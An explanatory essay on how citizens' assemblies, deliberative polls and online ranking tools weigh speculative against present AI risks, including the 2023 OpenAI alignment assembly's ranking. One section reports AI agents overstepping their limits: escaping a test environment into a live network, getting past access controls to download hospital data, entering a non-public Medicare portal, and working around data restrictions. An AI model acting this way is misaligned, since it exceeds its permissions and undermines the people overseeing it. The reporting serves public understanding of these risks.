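# How citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls weigh speculative and present AI risks

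## Citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and AI alignment

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who meet over several days, hear evidence on a public question and write recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lottery, a method called sortition, and usually adjust the selection so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar traits. A deliberative poll also begins with a random sample, but it produces survey results. Participants answer a questionnaire, receive briefing materials, discuss the subject and then answer the same questions again. Both formats are mini-publics, small groups that mirror a population and learn about an issue before giving a judgement. Smaller assemblies are often called citizens' juries or citizens' panels.

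The OECD has counted 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes them. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, credit two assemblies in Ireland with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Since 2023, companies, governments and non-profits in Britain, the European Union, the United States and Taiwan have asked such groups about artificial intelligence. The answers are hard to interpret without knowing the procedure, because organisers make many decisions before any participant speaks.

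### From the commission to the final report

An assembly starts with a commissioner, usually a public authority, which pays for the process and receives the result. The commissioner sets the remit, which is the question the members must answer and the limits on their answer. In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, Chwalisz gives the OECD's advice that the remit should be a neutral, plainly worded question about a defined public problem, and that the commissioner should publicly promise to respond to the recommendations. An assembly asked how hospitals should use AI will need different speakers, and will produce different worries, from one asked whether companies should build more powerful systems at all.

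Under the OECD principles, a separate team at arm's length from the commissioner should run the event and make the final decisions on process. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* adds an oversight group, for instance from a university, which can settle disputes between the parties.

Next comes the lottery. Organisers cannot simply draw names from the population and seat them, since many people decline. So the operator sends somewhere between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to people chosen at random, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A second lottery draws the panel from the pool, subject to quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, give the example of a panel of 100 in which between 20 and 23 members must have a college degree and exactly 50 must be women. Their preferred way of drawing the panel is easy to picture: take 100 names from the pool at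 random, check them against the quotas, throw the whole draw out if it fails, and repeat until one passes. (Done literally, this would take hopelessly long, so their algorithm reaches the same result by a shortcut.)

Quotas correct imbalances in the volunteer pool, which tends to contain too many graduates, but they also make the lottery unequal, because people from groups that seldom volunteer must get a better chance of selection than everyone else. Flanigan and colleagues measured this inequality. In one real case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal lottery would have given each of them a 6.4% chance. The older selection software gave the unluckiest volunteer at most 0.03%. Flanigan and colleagues designed a more even-handed algorithm that raised this minimum to 2.6% while still meeting every quota.

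An algorithm cannot correct for a trait that organisers did not measure. People who give up several weekends to discuss AI may well care more about it than others of the same age, sex and education, and census figures do not show the difference. Some organisers therefore add a quota on attitudes to the topic, though DemocracyNext warns against adding too many criteria, because each one makes a suitable panel harder to assemble.

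While the lottery runs, a content group of academics, independent experts and other interested parties with differing views prepares the evidence. It draws up the list of speakers and an information kit of some 50 to 200 pages. The project team, which includes the commissioner's own representatives, appoints the content group, so a commissioner with a preferred answer can indirectly influence what members read. The usual safeguards are to publish the names of the content group and to let members ask for extra speakers. Farrell, Curato and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deliberative Mini-Publics* that, on contentious matters, it is also essential for an advisory group to vet both the experts and the briefing materials.

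The sessions begin with a learning phase, in which experts get equal time to present and members question them. Campaigners and lobby groups may speak too, but Farrell and colleagues want organisers to tell members plainly that these are not independent voices. If organisers doubt they can find neutral experts, the advice is to balance experts with opposing views. This works tolerably when the experts disagree about what to do, but is much harder when they disagree about whether a danger exists.

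Members then talk in small groups, ideally seven or eight to a round table, with a trained facilitator who keeps any one person from taking over. Members of earlier assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands believed they had learned most in small groups like these. The groups draft recommendations, compare them and revise them several times. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* recommends showing the drafts to the commissioner, who may ask for clarification, but letting the members decide the final wording. The members vote on each recommendation, and only those with at least 75 to 80% support go into the report, which the members present to the commissioner in person.

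The OECD principles set a minimum of four full days for an assembly, and many national assemblies have run for 15 to 25 days. Local assemblies usually seat 25 to 40 people, while EU-level assemblies have seated 200. Budgets range from 47,500 dollars for a small assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

### How a deliberative poll differs

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers first survey a random sample, then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend discussing the topic. They send participants balanced briefing materials, which they also make public. Participants develop questions in small groups with trained moderators and put them to competing experts and politicians. At the end, they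 answer the original questionnaire again.

Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach agreement. The results show the percentage holding each opinion before and after deliberation, and opinions can move in several directions at once. At a 2007 poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma minority, the share who wanted the Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, while the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%.

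Opinions may change between two surveys for reasons other than the discussion, such as a news story. Researchers therefore often also survey a control group, a similar sample that answers the questionnaire twice without deliberating. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin's group, describes a large 2021 poll of Americans on climate and energy. An automated moderator ran 104 online groups with 962 deliberators in total, and 661 controls answered nearly the same questions over the same weeks. If deliberators and controls had shifted alike, the discussions could not have been the reason. The deliberators changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change, but they did not converge on everything. Most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

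In a 1991 passage quoted in Democracy's *Can We Deliberate Please*, Fishkin described the deliberative poll as a model of the opinions people would hold if they had a better opportunity to weigh the issues. Ordinary citizens have little reason to study policy, since one person's opinion hardly affects the outcome. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance. A poll of such people records reactions to headlines. The argument for deliberative polling is that if a random sample has time, information and a reason to pay attention, its conclusions represent those the entire population would reach under the same conditions.

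How believable this is depends mostly on the words "the same conditions". Nobody can test the claim by briefing a whole country. Different briefing papers might have led the sample to other conclusions, and Fishkin's group accepts that its claim to have provided good conditions needs constant scrutiny. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if deliberation changes minds a great deal, many of the people who stayed at home will disagree with the result and have no obvious reason to feel that it represents them. Whether a mini-public should have authority over them is a separate dispute.

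Scholars disagree about whether a deliberative poll is a mini-public. Farrell and colleagues hold that a mini-public must do more than survey its members and must end in a recommendation with reasons. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) lists deliberative polls among the mini-publics, alongside juries and panels. This wider usage is more convenient for AI, where organisers have used both citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls.

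The disagreement over names reflects a practical difference. Assembly members write their own proposals and can raise something the organisers never thought of, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can only answer the questions on the form. But a poll records minority views. If 40% of an assembly believed that AI might one day escape human control and the rest thought the idea far-fetched, a recommendation based on that belief would fail a 75% threshold and be left out of the report. The published results of a deliberative poll would include the 40%.

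### Polls, consultations and statement voting

An ordinary opinion poll questions a representative sample without briefing them first, so it measures people's existing views. An online consultation usually lacks a representative sample as well, because anyone may respond and those who do tend to feel most strongly. Both can still be useful. A government that wants to know how worried people are today should run an ordinary poll, because people who have spent a weekend with experts are no longer typical of the public.

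Two online tools that organisers have used for questions about AI fall between a survey and a discussion. On Polis, participants see short statements one at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. The software groups participants with similar voting patterns into clusters and shows where the clusters agree. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with nearly 6.9 million votes and found that much of the outcome depends on people other than the participants. The convener writes the opening statements, decides which new ones to admit and chooses whom to invite. The platform can report only between two and five clusters, whatever the real number of camps.

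Gelauff also mentions a project in which a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults used Polis to help draft a founding document for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A good sample makes such an exercise more informative than an open consultation, but it does not replace the briefing and debate that a mini-public would add.

*Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes how New York's city government used the website All Our Ideas to collect ideas for a greener city. Officials supplied 25 ideas, and the site showed visitors two at a time and asked which was better. Visitors could answer as many pairs as they liked and add their own ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and proposed 464 more ideas.

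The site turns these choices into a score from 0 to 100 for each idea, and organisers have used scores of this kind to rank AI risks. The model assumes that every respondent attaches a hidden value to every idea. If a respondent values idea A at a and idea B at b, the probability that they pick A over B is Φ(a − b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is one half when the values are equal and nearly 1 when a is much larger than b. A's score is the average of this probability over all respondents and rival ideas, times 100. A score of 50 means that A is as likely to win as to lose against a random rival.

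So the score is purely relative. Salganik and Levy note that a paired choice shows which of two items a person prefers, but not how they feel about either. The top item in a list of AI risks could be one that most voters consider mild, if they consider the others milder. The format forces people to set priorities, unlike a survey that lets them rate everything "very important", and public bodies have found that attractive. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports, for example, that New Jersey's AI Task Force used All Our Ideas to ask workers about the opportunities and challenges of generative AI.

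The name of a process is a poor guide to how it works. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, uses "alignment assembly" for processes that tie public input to a decision about AI, whether or not they include briefing and discussion.

### Three kinds of alignment priority

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend and value. The problem arises because developers train modern systems on large amounts of text and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so the resulting behaviour can differ from what they wanted. Part of the work is technical, and part is deciding what to aim for. "Alignment priorities" is a loose name for three kinds of decision that require quite different knowledge.

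One question is how a model should behave: what it should refuse, when it should defer to the user, and how much it may do without asking. Organisers can put this to the public fairly directly. In November 2025 the Stanford lab and a group of companies including Meta held a deliberative forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were content to let agents handle repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about complex medical and financial ones, and that they accepted more autonomy if the user kept final approval. Although this is a sponsor's summary of answers to questions about products, it is the sort of guidance a developer can act on. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the underlying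 issue as one of leeway and limits, with convenience and speed weighed against privacy and oversight.

A second decision is how much risk is acceptable, and with it how fast development should go. Before releasing a new model, how sure must a company be that the model will not help someone build a weapon? Should governments slow the whole field until safety methods improve? Many of the people who bear the risk will never use the product, so customers' preferences do little to settle these questions. Participants also have to weigh benefits they can picture against harms whose probability experts dispute.

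The remaining decision is which safety research to prioritise. Researchers can try to read a model's internal workings, build monitors that catch bad behaviour, or make systems harder to misuse, and money and talent spent on one are not available for the others. Lay participants can say which harms they most want to prevent, but choosing the research that would prevent them is largely a technical judgement, and a weekend of briefing will not teach most people enough to make it well.

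Evidence about one of these decisions does not apply to the others. For example, a company that learns that users want an approval button cannot infer how fast the public wants AI to advance. Some proposals for public deliberation on AI fall outside all three. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes assemblies that would decide on the public's behalf whether companies may train AI on people's data.

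AI became a subject for these exercises in 2023 for several reasons. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months a handful of companies were setting rules of behaviour for systems with millions of users, with little law to guide them. In May 2023 many leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which made it awkward to treat the matter as private business. The method was also already established. Governments had been commissioning more and more assemblies since about 2010, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab recommends deliberative polls for issues on which the public has little information. In *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future*, the lab gave that reason for its own work, citing a significant gap between the technology that companies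 are developing and the public's understanding of it. The experts who might close the gap are themselves divided. When announcing a symposium on AI agents, the lab observed that some regard the dangers as immediate and serious, and others as exaggerated or premature.

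## What separates a speculative AI risk from a present one

People use the words "immediate", "exaggerated" and "premature" to make different arguments about AI risk. Someone who calls a danger premature is making a claim about timing. Someone who calls it exaggerated doubts the evidence, or thinks the harm would be smaller than others claim. Public debate about AI usually combines these arguments into a single contrast between present and speculative risks.

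A present risk is a harm from AI that somebody has already documented, such as a recruitment program that favours men. A speculative risk is a harm that nobody has yet observed at the scale feared, so people have to estimate its probability from argument, extrapolation or early warning signs. The most extreme speculative risks are existential, meaning they threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

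Strictly speaking, the contrast between speculative and present risks is only about evidence. In practice, "speculative" also suggests that a harm is far away, and "present" that it is modest, but neither is necessarily true. Astronomers understand asteroid impacts well, and a large one would be catastrophic, but none is likely for a long time. A new kind of cyberattack might have no precedent and arrive next month. For any AI risk, it helps to ask separately when the harm would come, how good the evidence is, and how severe the harm would be.

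### Four cases

| Risk | When | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with deepfakes | Now | Strong | Ruinous for victims, limited for society so far |
| Job loss | Partly now; mass unemployment later, if at all | Mixed, because causes are hard to separate | From one household's income to a whole economy |
| AI-run cyberattacks | Now | Good that they occur, weak on how common they will become | From stolen files to a disabled hospital |
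| Loss of control | Unknown | Argument, plus small incidents | Up to extinction |

Deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings that imitate real people, pose both present and speculative risks. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid out about 25 million dollars after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The more speculative risk is that convincing fakes might become so common that people no longer agree on which recordings to believe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, calls this "loss of consensus reality". Some 21.6% of the experts put it among their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030, the same share that chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems. The experts' concern about a risk did not depend only on its severity, since overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth out of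 24 risks as a concern but twentieth for severity.

Job loss from AI covers two harms. One is that some employers already let software decide whom to dismiss, and a worker can point to the decision. The other is that AI does the work so cheaply that employers need fewer people. Firms cut jobs for many reasons, so it is much easier to count the cuts than to say how many AI caused, and forecasts of mass unemployment extrapolate from that uncertain estimate. One expert could tell a citizens' panel that job loss is a present risk and another that it is speculative, and both would be right if they meant different harms.

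Loss of control dominates arguments about the word "speculative" because it has the worst possible outcome and the weakest evidence. Many scenarios for it assume a machine at least as capable as a human in every area. But *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways in which existing systems could already worsen existential risks from other sources.

### The dispute around the Bletchley summit

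In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the roundtable chairs' conclusions from the first day. The roundtable on loss of control judged the systems of the time "relatively easily controlled", since they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning towards a goal and could do little in the real world. It concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that nobody knew whether a system able to evade human control was possible. But it also found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and it mentioned a possible pause in some parts of AI development. Considering a pause under that much uncertainty makes sense only if the harm would be very severe. A separate roundtable on AI in society also used the term existential threat, but for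 the societal risks that known systems pose to democracy, human rights and fairness.

In May 2023, Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *No need to wait for the future* that the emphasis on distant catastrophe diverts attention from discrimination, misinformation and the environmental impact of computing. They also denied that AI was on a path towards machines that surpass human intelligence. That June, a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, added that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment, weakens the case for regulating AI companies and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

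Two days before the AI summit, more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and several trade union federations, sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. According to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they called the summit a closed event that focused on remote risks while people were already losing jobs because of algorithmic decisions and facing unfair loan profiling and biometric surveillance. Connected by Data, a campaign group that helped coordinate the letter, also ran the People's Panel on AI, a mini-public that met alongside the summit.

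*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step of the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms. Extinction talk would first have to cause the effects that critics blame on it, such as hype and the prominence of technology executives, and those effects would then have to draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and hype about AI need not make anyone care less about biased algorithms. Some distraction remains plausible where the talk is abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist and openly plays down current harms.

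Others found the summit less one-sided than they had feared. Hawes and Hall (2023), in *After the Summit*, thought it reasonable to suspect that technology companies had influenced the agenda, but noted that no other forum seemed about to organise international work on long-term risks, while cooperation on nearer ones had begun elsewhere. Academics writing in The Conversation had expected the word "safety" to turn regulation into a technical problem for experts, but called their worries "somewhat misplaced" because the summit's declaration also covered human rights, fairness and privacy. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, questioned the need to choose between current and extreme risks, because work on current problems could help prevent the extreme ones.

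In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people can safely ignore it. As a simple illustration, a harm of size L with probability p has an expected loss of p × L, so a harm a thousand times worse deserves the same attention at a thousandth of the probability. Price took commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the human species.

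An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price replied that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that leading AI scientists are among those raising the alarm. This is a good answer to the *Nature* editorial's dismissal of existential risk as fearmongering, since thin evidence alone cannot justify ignoring a very large harm. It is a much weaker answer to the open letter, whose signatories also asked who had taken part when governments decided what to discuss.

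### An experiment on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of the distraction claim on 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

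The first experiment asked what AI was "capable" of causing, but the researchers later suspected that people were blending how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. Later participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

Headlines about AI catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but on the capability question they did not. One result did suggest distraction: in the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses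 tested (adjusted P = 0.051). When the larger third experiment repeated the question, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from chance.

Immediate harms also worried people more to begin with. Participants in the third experiment considered them likelier than existential ones but gave both about the same score for impact, which is odd because existential harms include threats to humanity's survival. The ten-point scale may have too little room at the top to separate the two, or people may have given lower impact scores to events they did not expect.

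The experiment is good evidence that a reader does not stop caring about biased algorithms after seeing a few frightening headlines. The participants were not a random sample of either country. They were recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender. More importantly, a person can rate every risk highly, but governments have limited budgets and summits have limited agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A citizens' panel also has limited time, so an hour spent hearing a speaker on extinction leaves an hour less for discrimination.

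Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### How the line moved in 2025 and 2026

The Bletchley roundtable gave three reasons for considering the AI systems of 2023 easy to control, and all three have weakened. The clearest measurements come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

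By December the AI Security Institute had built a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that there was also no security team on watch and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows what the models can do under favourable conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would succeed against a well-defended company.

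Attacks outside the laboratory fill part of that gap. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. In July 2026, in the Hugging Face incident, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, and its language is correspondingly dramatic. Sanabria (2026) is calmer in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*. He agrees that criminals use AI to write phishing messages, clone websites and sometimes run parts of an attack, but he sees little sign that they routinely use it to create attacks on previously unknown software flaws, probably because the old flaws are still profitable enough.

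A third set of events concerns AI agents that went beyond their instructions. OpenAI began to publish such cases after the Hugging Face incident, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by mid-October. In one, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data, although its written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical. OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of the cases until months later. Australia opened an urgent review after an OpenAI agent entered a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (Sandle, 2026, *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents*).

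Other incidents are more ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The human mistake matters as much here as the models' conduct. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour, such as working around restrictions on data, and rated its real-world impact as minimal.

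These events changed the answer to one of the three questions far more than the others. Documented cases now show that AI agents sometimes exceed the limits people set for them, and that their developers may take months to notice. Nobody has documented a system that people could not stop once they had noticed. Some experts will treat the incidents as near misses of the kind that precede a disaster, others as software faults that companies found and fixed. Experts may therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether loss of control is speculative or has begun. The date of a mini-public also matters, because a panel that considered loss of control "speculative" in 2023 was describing the evidence of that year, and its ranking may not carry over to 2026.

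### Public opinion without deliberation

To know what deliberation adds, we need to know what people think without it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides the broadest recent baseline. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country, with quotas for age, sex and education.

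The survey centered on a conjoint experiment, in which respondents repeatedly chose between two invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, left oversight to governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. Proposals that put safety first were chosen 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, roughly 56% against 44%. The other two features made only about a quarter as much difference.

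Respondents in every country preferred safety, most clearly in Britain, Germany and the United States, though the Chinese result was not statistically significant. Brazilian respondents slightly preferred that companies regulate themselves, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, and left-right ideology made no difference.

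The 12-point gap is a clear lean towards safety, but many people still chose innovation. Respondents also had some briefing, since each block of questions opened with a balanced account of benefits and risks. The survey cannot show which dangers they had in mind. It asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so a vote for safety might reflect fear of surveillance, unemployment or weapons outside human control. Hoes and Gilardi's study gives better evidence on this question, because its participants were more concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

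If a citizens' panel ends up preferring safety to speed and present harms to remote ones, its members may have held those views when they arrived. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, support for regulating AI rises with education and income, but well-educated, well-paid professionals insist less than other people on putting safety before innovation. A panel with too many graduates among its volunteers could therefore start out more supportive of regulation than the public but less insistent on safety.

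## Ranking risks by public vote in the OpenAI alignment assembly

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey could not show which dangers people had in mind when they chose safety over innovation. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project had asked 1,000 Americans a question closer to that one. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise, which ran online for two weeks. The organisers recruited a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, and told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Foundations paid for the work. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", agreeing to discuss the results with some of the participants and to reply to the report, but it did not commit to adopting anything.

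Participants completed the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ..." on All Our Ideas, the website that New York had used for its environmental plan. They chose between pairs of endings and added their own.

The organisers wanted results that a company could use, so they built the question around evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. In OpenAI Forum's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded conversation, the project's co-founder Divya Siddarth said it makes little sense to ask the public which evaluations to design. The team instead asked about worries and worked out in advance which tests the likely answers would correspond to. They also did not need to seek a consensus, because a company can test for several worries at once. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI admitted doubting at first whether this was the right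 question. Andresen's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (2023) describes the intended product as a prioritised list of risks to inform evaluations and the criteria for releasing a model.

The organisers wrote 92 statements to start the voting. Some named a harm, some concerned the people affected, and others concerned who should measure and reduce the risks, and how often. The pool therefore mixed risks with remedies from the first day. Participants added another 44 statements that passed moderation, bringing the total to 136.

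### How the priority score works

The Collective Intelligence Project calls its measure the "priority score" and describes it as a ratio of wins to losses. That is slightly loose. Salganik and Levy, whose full statistical model takes many hours to run, give the simpler formula that the website uses so that visitors can see scores immediately. If a statement has won w contests and lost l, then

score = (w + 1) / ((w + 1) + (l + 1)) × 100

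A statement's score is the percentage of contests it has won, with one imaginary win and loss added to make the scores of statements with few votes more stable. A statement with 29 wins and 14 losses scores 30/45, or 67. A new statement with no votes scores 50, and winning its first contest raises its score to 2/3, or 67. A score of 67 can therefore come from 43 votes or from one. The tables in the 2023 report give scores but not vote counts.

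Salganik and Levy acknowledge two weaknesses in the shortcut. It ignores the strength of the opposition, so a win over an unpopular statement counts as much as a win over the favourite. It also counts votes rather than people, so one person can shift a score by voting repeatedly. Suppose 20 people each vote once on a statement about AI takeover and eight of them pick it. Its score is 9/22, or 41. If one enthusiast then keeps voting, meets the statement ten more times and picks it every time, the record becomes 18 wins and 12 losses, and the score rises to 19/32, or 59.

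In practice the damage is usually smaller than this. Voters cannot choose which pairs they see, and in Salganik and Levy's two case studies the quick scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with those from the full model. The overall order is therefore fairly trustworthy, but small gaps within it are not. A statement that appeared in 200 contests would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, more than the gap between first and fifth place in the AI exercise.

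Asking people to choose between pairs still has an advantage over asking them for ratings. *Implementing Active Ranking* (2026) argues that one person's 7 is another person's 4, so an average rating mixes people's opinions of an item with their scoring habits. Choosing between two items avoids this. In *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), Citizens Foundation, the Icelandic non-profit that runs the website, calls the outcome a "defensible ranking" that companies and public bodies can act on.

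### What came top and bottom

| Score | Statement, shortened |
|---|---|
| 67 | People fully understand AI and do not over-rely on it |
| 66 | There is enough regulation to make AI good for society |
| 64 | Controls check facts, detect hate speech and violence, and block harmful answers |
| 64 | AI helps people and does not hurt them |
| 63 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about what it does |
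| 37 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with |
| 37 | People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends |
| 35 | AI is dangerous and needs regulation like that for nuclear weapons |
| 33 | AI systems are free to speak as they wish, as people are |
| 20 | Drop the regulations and disclaimers and let AI run wild |

The top-ranked item lost about one in three of its contests, and the scores near the top are close together.

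Participants wrote all five of the top statements. In New York, residents wrote eight of the top ten, which Salganik and Levy explained by saying that residents' ideas far outnumbered the officials' and varied more in quality, so the best of them were very good. Greater numbers cannot explain the assembly's result, since the organisers' statements outnumbered the participants' two to one. If authorship made no difference, participants would have had about a 0.3% chance of taking all five top places.

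The top five statements probably benefited from their wording. They are broad, and several combine multiple wishes. The third-place statement covers fact-checking, hate speech, planned violence and harmful questions, so a voter who cared about any one of these had a reason to pick it. Voters would also find it hard to oppose AI that helps people. The organisers wrote their own statements to match particular tests, which made them narrower and gave each voter fewer reasons to like them.

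Small differences in wording mattered elsewhere too. A statement about AI that spreads misinformation ranked 8th, while one about its use for disinformation ranked 35th. One of the bottom five statements may contain a typing error. The report prints it as a wish for a model that "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with", perhaps with "not" missing after "does". If so, and if voters saw the same version, they were sensibly rejecting a flattering chatbot, and the low score doesn't show how much flattery worries them.

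The organisers then sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores within each. The appendix to their report lists the categories in this order:

| Place | Category | Statements | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Remedy |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Remedy |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | Remedy |
| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Risk |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | Risk |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Risk |
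| 7 | Ecosystem (monopoly, arms races) | 6 | Risk |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | Risk |
| 9 | Social and economic | 21 | Risk |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Risk |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | 18 | Risk |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | 3 | Risk |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Risk |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | 9 | Risk |
| 15 | Non-interference | 3 | Remedy |

The counts add up to 166, more than the 136 statements in the pool, so some evidently belong to more than one category. "Non-interference", which covers complaints about heavy-handed regulation, came last by a wide margin.

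The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people want regulation, care more about good governance than about any specific risk, want to avoid over-reliance on technology that nobody understands, and worry about misuse. The organisers conceded that the top concerns went beyond evaluations, the subject they had designed the exercise around. This counts in favour of the method, because participants were able to tell the organisers that the chosen subject was too narrow.

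### Did the public rank speculative risks low?

"Advanced AI", the category for systems that take over or develop survival instincts, came sixth in the table, behind governance and misuse. The only statement in the bottom five that treats AI as a grave danger compares it to nuclear weapons. These results may seem to show that the public thought speculative risks were not worth worrying about.

Even taken at face value, the table does not support this reading. Of its 15 categories, four are remedies and 11 are types of risk. Going by the category order alone, participants ranked "Advanced AI", which includes takeover, third among the risks, ahead of unequal treatment, job loss and legal violations. Critics of the Bletchley summit accused governments of neglecting these documented harms.

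That conclusion would also be too strong, because the order depends on which statements the organisers wrote. Suppose a category has nine statements that each score 55. Adding one clumsy or extreme statement that scores 35 lowers the average to 53, which could drop the category several places if the others are close. The scores also depend on each other, because every contest has one winner and one loser. If the organisers had written another 30 popular statements about oversight, the statements about takeover would have been paired with more popular statements and lost more often, even if nobody had changed their mind about takeover.

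The categories don't separate speculative risks from present ones. "Misuse" includes scams, which are common, and biological weapons made with the help of AI, which are speculative. "Oversight" covers whether people can monitor and control AI systems, so people worried about biased software in a job centre and people worried about human extinction both have reason to vote for it.

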